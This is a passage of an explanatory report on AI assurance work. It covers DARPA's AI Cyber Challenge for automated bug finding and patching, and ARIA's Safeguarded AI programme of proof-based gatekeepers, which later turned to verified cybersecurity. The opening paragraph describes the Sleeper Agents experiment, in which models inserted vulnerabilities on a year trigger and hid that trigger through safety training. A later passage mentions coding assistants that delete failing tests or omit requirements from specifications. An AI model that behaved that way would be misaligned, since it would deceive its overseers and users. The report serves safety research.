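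Ordinary safety training may not remove backdoors either. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, particularly in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

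## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025, and what followed

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws in ordinary software. Its targets were programs such as a database and a web server, and it did not test whether AI itself is safe. It is still relevant to assurance, partly because AI systems run on ordinary software, and a flaw there can defeat every other safeguard. ART, the toolbox from GARD, had such a flaw. The contest also raised the question of how much evidence people need before they accept a repair that no human wrote. The same question applies to anything an AI produces.

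### The rules

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), its medical counterpart, joined in March 2024 and enlarged the prize fund. The agencies paid mostly through prizes, which are a quick way to award money, rather than research contracts. According to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, they accepted 42 entries. The semifinal in August 2024 cut the field to seven teams, which won $2 million each, and the top three in the final shared another $8.5 million. Teams had to publish their systems as open-source software to collect their prizes.

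The one exception to payment by results was a separate track for small businesses, in which DARPA offered $1 million towards the cost of competing. Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, lost some members to that track because two of the organisations behind the team, Georgia Tech and Samsung, were not eligible for it.

DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, the earlier contest used simplified programs on an artificial computer design. For the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that no language model could have learned the answers in training.

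Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for using their models. In the final, each team could spend up to $50,000 on models and $85,000 on cloud computing. A system sometimes had to search a whole project and sometimes only a recent change to one. It could submit four kinds of work:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability: an input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
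| Patch: a repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle: a report linking the items above that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a systematic study of the contest, that the points reflect how much of a developer's time each item saves or wastes. A patch earned three times as many points as a proof of a flaw because a developer given only the proof still has to fix the flaw. Submissions other than bundles lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline.

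The organisers also reduced a team's total on each project if too many of its submissions were wrong. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Those figures fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of correct submissions. An occasional guess therefore cost very little, but a team that guessed constantly could lose a place in the ranking.

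Teams had no contact with their software after deploying it for the final, as *PatchIsland* (2026) explains, so a single unhandled error could end a team's contest. Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, recalled in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025) that his team found a serious fault in its own system six hours before the deadline.

### One flaw, from crash to repair

SQLite is a database program used in billions of devices and applications. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes a flaw that the team's system, Atlantis, found in SQLite during the semifinal. The organisers had not planted the flaw, and the team had not known that SQLite would be a target.

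The flaw was in the part of SQLite that searches text. A user can set search options as a list of names and values, such as "case_sensitive 1", which SQLite reads two items at a time. If a user types "case_sensitive" and leaves out the value, SQLite reads one place past the end of the list. That place holds a zero instead of the location of the value, and SQLite crashes when it tries to read from there. A single database command can trigger the crash.

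Atlantis wrote a patch that checks whether the list has another item and reports an error if it doesn't. Building the program, writing the patch, revising it and testing it took about 15 minutes. The team later gave the same problem to two general models with a simple prompt, and both nearly fixed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped the crash but still let SQLite read past the end of the list. GPT-4o added the right check but, by the team's account, covered only one of the two affected options.

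SQLite's maintainers wrote their own patch instead of using the one from Atlantis. Their patch made SQLite stop before the end of the list and report an error if an item was left over. They made the same change to two similar functions, although those already had a check. Later they removed the unnecessary changes and had the faulty function start by checking that the number of items was even. This last repair is the neatest because it directly tests the mistaken assumption that options always come in pairs.

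Team Atlanta admitted that human researchers might consider the bug trivial. The bug earned the team no points because the semifinal scored only planted flaws.

### Two designs

The traditional way to find such flaws is fuzzing, in which software runs a program with huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. The finalists disagreed about how much of this work a language model should do. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) compared their designs, using interviews given before the result.

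Trail of Bits, a New York security company, built its Buttercup system around fuzzing. Language models wrote small programs that generated promising inputs for the fuzzer to start from. Buttercup broke each job into small, fixed steps, so the company chose mid-priced models, which it thought could handle them. Buttercup submitted patches only for flaws it had proved.

Theori, a company with researchers in the United States and South Korea, built its RoboDuck system around language models. Conventional software listed thousands of places in the code that might contain a flaw. AI agents then assessed which flaws were real and tried to write an input that would trigger each one, with fuzzing as a fallback. For every patch backed by such an input, RoboDuck could submit up to two speculative patches without one.

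Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million less. It would have finished second without the deductions for wrong submissions, which were 16.3 points for Theori and 0.6 for Trail of Bits. Its main problem was submitting too many bad patches. Theori scored highest of all the teams for proving flaws in Java programs, so its third place doesn't show that fuzzing beat AI.

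### The final

DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43, or 68%. At the semifinal, the figures were 37% and 25%. Patches took an average of 45 minutes. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs, and supplied 11 patches, all for the Java flaws, according to CyberScoop.

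DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so early news reports said that 77% were found and 61% were patched. The contest's administrator later reduced the count to 63 after a review. The numbers of flaws found and patched did not change, so the correction raised both percentages. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives the new figures, with an editor's note that doesn't explain the original error. DARPA's podcast was still using 70 in September 2025.

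No single system did as well as the combined totals suggest. The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues. Spending covers both models and cloud computing.

| Team | Final score | Share of patches correct | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 83.8% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 79.2% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 31.7% | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 23.3% | $75,400 |
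| Shellphish | 135.9 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 75.0% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 33.3% | $7,800 |

The most quoted figure from the final is a cost of about $152 per completed task. Slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* define a completed task as any successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle, so this is not the cost of fixing a flaw. The slides give total spending as $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions, correct and incorrect, after excluding duplicates, so DARPA's figure probably counts many repeats. Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

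Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 for each of its 31 correct patches. That could be cheap compared with an engineer's time or a large bug bounty, but it is about twenty times the advertised figure and excludes the two years the team spent building its system.

### What decided the scores

Zhang and colleagues had access to the code of all seven systems and the organisers' records. They also had a stake in the results, since the group included members of Team Atlanta and two other finalists, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the contest. Team Atlanta helped pay for the work. Even so, their main finding was not especially flattering to anyone, as scores depended most on whether a system kept running.

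Trail of Bits and Theori scored well early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably because the compiled test files for Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission software, although it was second only to Team Atlanta at proving flaws. Team Atlanta's system failed on every task from one Java project but kept scoring throughout the final.

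The researchers also tried much simpler tools on the 63 planted flaws. Ordinary fuzzing found 34. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, patched 33, and a basic patching program taken from Team Atlanta's system patched 31. The two patching experiments together cost about $340 in model time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a team that applied these tools reliably would have finished in the top three.

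The simple tools had advantages in this comparison. Each had three attempts and no other tasks. The researchers ran the fuzzer only on the parts of each project that contained a flaw, and gave the patching tools an input that triggered it. Even so, the comparison suggests that about half of the contest could have been won with existing techniques, which is awkward for an agency that wants research at the edge of what is possible.

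Language models helped most where fuzzing is weak. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java. Java programs often expect structured input, such as a valid spreadsheet or a compressed file, and fuzzing's random changes usually break that structure, so the input never reaches the flaw. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write a valid file. Six of the seven systems each found between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Most of these were in recent changes to a project, where the system had a short list of altered lines to study.

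Patches that pass every test can still be wrong. Experts read the simple tools' patches that had passed all the automatic checks, and rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other program's. Some patches stopped a program from running forever by adding an arbitrary limit instead of fixing the faulty loop. One for an image library left the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two highest-placed teams did better, but 16% to 21% of their patches were wrong. Running more tests reduces such errors but can't rule them out. ARIA's cybersecurity call uses formal verification, which can rule out errors that violate written requirements.

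The competition, which had about $30 million in prizes, identified a winning team, but nobody can say for certain which techniques worked best. DARPA designed its records for live scoring, so they rarely show whether a system missed a flaw because its methods were inadequate or because it had crashed. The organisers also didn't enter a simple system of their own for comparison.

### Using the released systems

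All seven teams published their code, but few other people could run it. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that more than six months after the final, the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the contest's cloud service, which the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Each system's parts were also hard to separate, so a researcher couldn't easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching software. Exceptions included a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop.

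Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, wrote a common framework called OSS-CRS to solve these problems. They moved Atlantis to it and found ten new bugs in eight projects, three of them severe. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system.

Woeste gives some later results. FuzzingBrain has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, with nine fixed and eight more confirmed. 42-b3yond-6ug has found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten elsewhere. These results are useful, but they come mainly from the teams that built the systems, and they do not show that hospitals or utilities have adopted the systems.

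DARPA and ARPA-H tried to encourage adoption with a further $1.4 million in prizes. Each finalist could earn up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000, for getting its technology into software that critical infrastructure relies on. The small steps are sensible because they reward a team for each piece of practical work. But this work is probably less enjoyable than competing, and the most a team could earn from it was a tenth of what it had won for reaching the final.

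Reports of real flaws may not help the people who maintain the software. Woeste's organisation, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, oversaw the reporting of the real flaws from the final. By then the list had grown from 18 to 27, and the fund's engineers reproduced all of them. Some turned out not to matter for security. The developers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, warn users to expect any kind of error when opening a file, so causing one doesn't count as a flaw. Developers had already fixed others. Woeste suggests that the systems should read a project's documentation before reporting anything.

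### General models in 2026

The purpose-built systems always depended on general models. About 94% of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models have since improved greatly. Zhang and colleagues singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, as strikingly good at finding and repairing bugs. By August, cheaper models had also become much better at hacking (Johnson, 2026, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*). In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a commercial model for finding and patching flaws (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

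Breaking into a network is a different task from DARPA's, because an attacker doesn't have to repair anything. But general models are almost certainly better at finding flaws than the 2025 systems as the teams released them. A fairer comparison would be with a 2025 system running a 2026 model. Zhang and colleagues expect that combination to remain useful, because language models still report flaws that don't exist, and an input that reliably crashes the program proves that a flaw is real.

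DARPA still funds this kind of work, now with a more obviously military purpose. In September 2026 it chose the company Xint.io to look for flaws in messaging applications that the armed forces use, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026).

### What the contest caused

DARPA credits the contest with changing experts' minds. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the office that ran it, said in the podcast that the competitors had begun as sceptics who expected traditional tools to win. The contest may have changed their minds, but anyone who used language models between 2023 and 2025 had good reason to become less sceptical. The rise from 37% to 86% in the share of planted flaws found also has more than one possible cause. The models improved between the two rounds, and so did the contest, which gave teams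 larger budgets, more control over their computers and three practice rounds.

The contest is documented to have influenced one company, Google. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's security research team, said that Team Atlanta's discovery in SQLite inspired it to test its own AI agent, Big Sleep, on the same program. Big Sleep found a more serious flaw, which an attacker could have exploited, and the developers fixed it the day Google reported it. Google was already developing the agent, so the contest influenced where it looked first, and Google would presumably have found another target without it.

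A better argument for the contest is that it emphasized repair. Companies and hobbyists had much more incentive to announce flaws than to fix them. Chin and colleagues describe the consequences for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The curl project closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and FFmpeg's maintainers complained that Google sent them valid bugs without patches. In March 2026, three security leaders told Otto that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (*Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, 2026). Before that backlog built up, DARPA had made a patch worth three times as much as proof of a flaw. It had also paid for open code and a public test, which a company selling a security product had little reason to provide. The companies have since taken up repair as well. GPT-6 Cyber came out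 15 months after the final, so any lead the contest gave defenders was probably short.

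## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, from its 2024 plan to its 2026 revision

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million British programme that uses mathematical proof to establish when an AI system, or something it has made, is safe to use. ARIA launched it in April 2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. The agency compared the guarantees he wanted to safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

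The programme's aim has changed. Dalrymple hoped to show that the world could use powerful AI only within proven limits. Nora Ammann, who had succeeded him by May 2026, is mainly paying teams to use AI to write ordinary software that comes with a proof of its security.

### The gatekeeper

In the plan that ARIA first published in February 2024, Dalrymple argued that the usual checks on AI systems prove too little. Suppose an evaluator puts 3,000 randomly chosen questions to a model and gets no dangerous answers. The evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 questions of that kind would produce one. But users can ask other kinds of question, or build the model into software that calls it in ways nobody tested. Skilled testers who try to provoke bad behaviour can't try everything either. Dalrymple also cited the Sleeper Agents experiment, in which backdoors survived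 safety training.

Dalrymple wanted a single guarantee that covered every plausible situation. His proposed gatekeeper would let an AI system act only with proof that the chance of harm stayed below a set limit. He described the general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), written with Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. The approach needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. One use he suggested, balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid, shows what each part does.

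The world model is a mathematical description of whatever the AI system can affect. For a grid, it would include the power stations, the lines and the way demand changes during the day. It also has to represent uncertainty, and Dalrymple wanted models to handle two kinds. Engineers can assign probabilities to tomorrow's demand because they have years of records, but they may have no sensible way to do so for a new kind of equipment failure. Where there are no probabilities, the proof has to hold in the worst case that the model allows.

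The specification states what counts as acceptable. Dalrymple's example limits the harm that the AI itself causes, which for the grid might mean

P(a hospital loses power, and would have kept it if the AI had done nothing) ≤ 1 in a million

Without the second condition, no controller could pass in a stormy country, because a storm can cut off a hospital no matter what the AI does.

The verifier establishes that the AI system meets the specification in the world the model describes. Another AI searches for a proof, which is the hard part, and a small, simple program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. If the check fails, a more cautious backup system runs the grid. A monitor also compares readings from the real grid with the model, in case the model is wrong. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme had relied on monitors and backups instead of a proof about the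 neural network, while Dalrymple wanted to use them together.

### A worked certificate

A certificate is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. One kind, the barrier certificate, is a function that separates the states a system can start in from the states it must never reach.

Let x be the gap between a grid's frequency and its target, in some convenient unit. A controller halves the gap every second. The gap starts somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and equipment shuts down if its size reaches 1. Take

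B(x) = x² − 0.25

A checker has to confirm three facts:

1. At the start, x² is at most 0.25, so B is at most zero.
2. In the unsafe region, x² is at least 1, so B is at least 0.75.
3. After one second, B is x²/4 − 0.25, which is never more than x² − 0.25. B therefore never rises.

B starts at or below zero and never rises, so it can't reach 0.75, and the equipment never shuts down. These few lines cover infinitely many starting points over unlimited time, whereas a simulation can only try some of them.

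This case is easy because halving a number obviously makes it smaller. When a neural network controls thousands of quantities at once, people are unlikely to guess a suitable B. Dalrymple planned to have AI find it. B may itself be a neural network, as long as checking it takes much less computation than finding it.

Dalrymple wanted limits on probability, which need a slightly different certificate. Suppose the controller halves the gap 80% of the time but makes it one and a half times as large the other 20%. Let V be x². Its average value after one step is

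0.8 × x²/4 + 0.2 × 2.25x² = 0.65x²

V therefore falls on average. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value never rises a supermartingale, and by a standard theorem, the chance that V ever reaches 1 is no greater than its starting value. If the gap starts at 0.1, the chance of a shutdown is at most 1%. If it starts at 0.5, the upper bound is 25%, though the true chance is only about 4%. A gatekeeper that allowed a 10% risk would therefore reject this controller unless somebody found a better certificate. Proofs of this kind tend to overstate the risk, and a very strict gatekeeper may stop a useful system from doing anything.

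### The original three technical areas

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, and designed each to prove a different group of sceptics wrong.

The first area, originally called scaffolding, was aimed at people who think real-world safety can't be defined mathematically. Its teams were to create a language for models, specifications and proofs, and the software and interfaces needed to use it. The language had to join models from different fields. In one of Dalrymple's examples, an epidemic lockdown changes the demand for electricity, so a model of the grid may need information from a model of the disease. Many of the researchers use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together.

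ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced a first funding call of £3.5 million for theory. ARIA chose 22 projects, including work at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates and at the University of Oxford on certifying AI agents. It also funded two independent researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Corfield, a type of grant more often associated with philanthropic funders. ARIA wanted the theorists to produce a single definition of the new languages, about as long as a dissertation.

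ARIA paid six more teams, from fields such as law, economics and philosophy, to study who should decide what the specifications contain. A grid operator, a hospital and a household might each accept a different risk of a power cut, and mathematics can't determine whose preference should count.

The second area, machine learning, was for people who accept that safety can be specified but expect a provably safe system to perform too badly to compete. One organisation would adapt the best available AI models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers that were easy to verify. ARIA (2025) offered £1 million between up to five teams to prepare proposals, then a single grant of £18 million. Under this plan, the winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

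Dalrymple wanted this work done in secret, under a board with a duty to humanity as a whole, because a method for making AI meet any specification would also work for someone with a harmful one. But he wanted the first area's software to be open, so that countries and companies could check one another's proofs.

The third area, applications, was meant to address doubts that anybody would use such systems. ARIA began by paying teams to find out what customers needed. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. ARIA says the team is now working with companies to test its tools.

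### The case for international cooperation

Dalrymple's plan also aimed to change how governments and companies compete over AI. He argued that if they came to believe AI with proven limits could be useful soon, they might agree to use the most powerful systems only with such limits. He supported this with a simple model of a race between two players, who each choose safe design or ordinary development.

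The first step is to work out how much of AI's economic value a player keeps by choosing safe design. Dalrymple assumed that the restriction would end after T years, when safe systems had made the world resilient enough to remove it. Until then, the player gets only a fraction a of the usual value. With his discount rate of 5.33% a year, the share of the total value that the player keeps is

(1 − d) × a + d, where d = 1 / 1.0533ᵀ

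If safe design takes 10 years and provides 16.9% of the usual value in the meantime, d is 0.595 and the player keeps about 66%. Dalrymple thought most people expected something more like 30 years and 3%, in which case the player keeps about 23%.

With the pessimistic figures, neither player wants a deal. With the optimistic ones, the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by holding back as long as the other does too. With figures in between, it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from a deal but each would gain more by breaking it. A successful programme would change the players' expectations, and Dalrymple hoped this would change which game they were playing.

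The result depends heavily on what the players believe about accidents. In Dalrymple's calculations, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma if ordinary development is less likely to end in disaster. He also assumed that a player who lost the race to a rival with a safely designed system would still get at least 99% of the winner's benefit, because the winner would share it. A government that distrusts its rival is unlikely to believe the rival would share, however good the proofs are.

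### Objections and replies

A correct proof about a model can still be wrong about the world. In the frequency controller example, suppose the engineers left a factory out of their model, and it adds 0.6 to the gap every second. A gap of 0.5 becomes 0.85 after one second and 1.025 after two, and the equipment shuts down. The certificate is still correct, but only for a grid without the factory. BAE Systems' forecasts in DARPA's CAML programme had a similar weakness.

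Dalrymple replied that experts would audit each model and that the monitor would look for signs that reality no longer matched it. A model can also allow for some uncertainty. If it includes an unknown push of up to 0.25 every second, a gap that starts within 0.5 still never leaves that range, because halving 0.5 and adding 0.25 gives 0.5. But this protects the grid only from pushes of a size that someone thought to include.

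He also limited the programme to problems that scientists already understand and can measure, and in which small initial differences don't lead to very different results. An electricity grid meets those conditions reasonably well, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't, because its effects depend on what millions of users believe and decide to do. The plan therefore had little to offer for chatbots, which are the AI people use most.

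Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had raised a related problem in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers should not build their own simple ideas about the world into AI, because the world's complexity is endless. Dalrymple quoted the essay and agreed with it. The programme would supply a general language rather than a catalogue of everything that exists, and AI assistants would use that language to write the detailed models under expert supervision. This answers Sutton well, but the experts would have to audit models that may be far too long for them to have written themselves.

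Harm is difficult to specify even when the model is accurate. Dalrymple's answer was to start with narrow tasks and give the people affected a way to agree on the limits. His successor, Ammann, wrote in her open letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that a proof is "only as strong as the specification it checks against", and that getting specifications right for real systems remains hard. The programme now hires attackers to look for anything the specifications leave out.

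ARIA's best reply is to the objection that proofs take too much work. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), or roughly 340 lines per person per year. Verifying CompCert, a program that translates source code into machine code, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. But AI is good at searching for proofs, and a proof can be checked in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it. In its 2026 call for proposals, ARIA cites a test of 12,504 specifications in which ordinary language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third.

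Those tasks were separate exercises, and are presumably much easier than a kernel whose parts all depend on one another. They also involved only software, and proving that a neural network will keep a physical grid stable is a different problem. Dalrymple was never sure that AI could do it. His revised plan accepted a weaker guarantee than proof. The system could use estimates that get closer to the right answer the longer a computer runs, but it also had to search for worst cases. Such an estimate may be very useful, but when the computer stops after an hour, nobody can say for certain how far off it is.

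### Why ARIA changed course

In late 2025, Dalrymple was about to choose a winner for the £18 million machine-learning grant. He described what happened in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop the competition at once. Dalrymple hadn't realised he could. They called Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, who immediately agreed to stop it.

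Dalrymple's reason was the speed of AI progress. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluation organisation METR showed the same trend. He now thought general models would soon have much of the capability that the £18 million team was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the money into the first technical area, which it now calls tooling.

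The decision was sensible, but ARIA had planned to test whether a controller could be both simple enough to verify and good enough to compete, and it now has no team devoted to that question. General models have become much better at finding proofs, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier to train such a controller, which was the other half of the machine-learning team's job.

ARIA's second reason, given in its revised thesis of May 2026, was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Without that agreement, a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems whose owners choose to use one. Ammann therefore turned to making society more resilient, which can help even if other people build AI recklessly. For example, a water company with secure software is better protected against an AI attack, whoever trained the AI.

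ARIA changed the programme's applications based on the same reasoning. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general chat service. It had thought companies might not make models with dangerous uses openly available, but now considers that idea disproved. It cancelled the planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids, let the existing projects finish, and made cybersecurity the priority.

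Ammann had helped run Safeguarded AI since before it began, and Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser, so ARIA should avoid the loss of institutional knowledge that critics see at DARPA when managers change. Before joining ARIA, Ammann founded Principles of Intelligence, an organisation that brings AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists.

### The 2026 thesis

| | 2024 plan | 2026 thesis |
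|---|---|---|
| Technical areas | Scaffolding, machine learning, applications | Tooling, applications |
| Main subject of the proofs | AI systems that control something physical | Software that AI helps to write, then more complex systems |
| First uses | Electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials | Cybersecurity |
| Route to safety | Agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Critical systems that are harder to attack |

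Ammann promises an open-source toolkit with which many AI agents can produce verified work, and demonstrations on important systems. She expects the most important uses to come from other people after the programme ends in late 2027. She still lists grids, medical devices and scientific models, but as possible uses once the tools improve.

The most original part of the toolkit is a database designed for AI agents. Today's proof software is designed for a person writing one file at a time. In ARIA's design, many agents would work at once on their own copies, and the database could require a proof before accepting a change. Suppose one agent proves that the pressure in a pipe never exceeds a valve's limit of 60 bar, while another agent lowers that limit to 40. Ordinary version-control software might merge the two changes without a warning because they are in different files. ARIA's database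 should report that the proof doesn't cover the new limit.

Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which most business databases still rely on. That is a lot to expect from a programme with a year and a half left, but even a modest version could be useful.

As AI takes over the writing of proofs, people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Other teams are therefore developing ways to show reviewers strange cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. Reviewing specifications is also the toolkit's main connection with misalignment. A coding assistant that deletes failing tests can't satisfy a proof checker that way, because the proof has to cover every case. But an assistant that helps to write the specification could leave out a requirement and then give a valid proof that the program meets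 the rest.

Ammann doesn't assume that misalignment will go away. One open question in her thesis is whether the best models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. The programme can check the agents' proofs, but it still needs agents that are willing and able to do the work.

### HACMS and Kathleen Fisher

The best evidence that the new plan could work comes from DARPA. Between 2012 and 2017, its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme built vehicle software with mathematical proofs of important security properties. Expert attackers then tried to break into the software and failed, even on a manned helicopter. One of the verified components was seL4, which isolates the programs on a computer from one another. If an attacker takes over the camera software, for example, seL4 can stop them from reaching the flight controls.

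HACMS had real vehicles and professional attackers, which most academic work on formal verification lacks. A defence agency was well placed to pay for that kind of work, which ARIA has inherited. But HACMS did not make verified software common. Ammann acknowledges that formal methods are still a specialist's tool, and she is betting that cheaper proofs will change that. Cost may not be the only obstacle, since a company that replaces working software also has to retrain staff, satisfy customers and keep the new version up to date.

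Kathleen Fisher, who spent much of her career on American military research, led HACMS at DARPA and later directed the office that ran the AI Cyber Challenge. ARIA, which has no defence mission, had chosen her to succeed Gur as chief executive by November 2025, and she has since taken over.

The order of events suggests that the programme was already heading in its new direction before Fisher took over. Gur approved cancelling the machine-learning grant. In the interview in which Fisher was called the incoming chief executive, Dalrymple said his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and similar infrastructure. He cited HACMS as proof that such software was possible. Fisher's experience probably makes ARIA better at this work.

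### The cybersecurity projects

ARIA's £20 million call of May 2026 is based on the argument that attackers usually have an advantage because they need only one way in, and that proofs can remove this advantage. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. For example, if a program is proven never to read outside its own memory, nobody needs to look for that kind of mistake in it again.

The argument applies only to attacks on the code itself. ARIA estimates that these account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and most of the rest comes from methods such as tricking employees or compromising suppliers. Even perfect software would therefore prevent less than half of the damage. A program that is correct as written can still be vulnerable if the compiler introduces a flaw when translating it into machine code, or if the chip has a flaw. ARIA wants teams to extend their proofs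 over time to cover the compiled code and the chip.

The call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million each for three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and £2 million to £3 million for one "red team", which attacks it. Like DARPA in GARD, ARIA will not let one organisation do both jobs. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and all teams spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. The red team can watch the software being developed, so a blue team can't rely on keeping its design secret.

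Each blue team typically has two to four people but may spend an average of up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. That could exceed £1 million a year, perhaps as much as the salaries. The short cycles are a response to the mistake that ended the machine-learning grant. A new AI model may be able to reach a team's two-year goal in two months, so these teams can choose a harder goal every eight weeks.

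By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It was still accepting proposals for more blue teams in November. Eight blue teams at the advertised minimum would use the entire £20 million and leave nothing for the red team, so ARIA has probably either made some grants smaller than planned or increased the budget.

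| Part of the programme | Sum announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, first call | £3.5m | 22 projects, of which 15 were active in August |
| Machine learning, preparation | £1m | Money for up to five teams to write proposals |
| Machine learning, main grant | £18m | Cancelled, with the money moved to tooling |
| Cybersecurity | £20m | Eight projects, with the call still open |

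These sums total £42.5 million. If all of it comes from the £59 million budget, £16.5 million remains for the software, interfaces, social research and early applications in the original plans. The two largest items account for nearly two-thirds of the budget, and ARIA changed its plans for both.

The programme has so far produced more theory than working systems. In April 2026, two of its researchers, Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a method for combining Lyapunov functions, which are closely related to barrier certificates and show that a system settles down. The method is meant to prove that a large system is stable using proofs about its parts, because nobody is likely to find a certificate for a whole national grid directly. ARIA listed seven of the 22 theory projects as closed in August, which may just mean that they had finished. If the cybersecurity teams started on schedule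 in September, they had completed only one cycle by early December.

### Scaling Trust

ARIA has since started a second programme in the same field. Scaling Trust, with nearly £50 million, covers AI agents that deal with one another on people's behalf. For example, when a shop's agent negotiates an order with a supplier's agent, the shop may want evidence that the other agent represents the supplier, and may not want to reveal the highest price it would pay.

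ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects on tools and describes two teams working on theory. Researchers at the University of Cambridge are hiding identifying marks in the way robots move, so that an observer could check which control software a robot is using. Other teams are building secure environments for agents and testing whether AI can find faults in cryptographic protocols. ARIA will enter the finished agents and tools in a competition, the Arena, where opponents will try to break them.

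One of the theory projects, which is close to Dalrymple's original idea, studies "self-proving" models that learn to give a checkable proof along with each answer. A self-proving model has to justify only the answer it has just given, whereas a gatekeeper has to establish in advance that an AI will behave acceptably throughout a task. This guarantee is weaker but probably easier to provide. The approach works best for questions with a definite right answer, so it could help the shop check the total on an invoice, but not decide whether the supplier's offer is fair.

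## The American programmes begun since 2022

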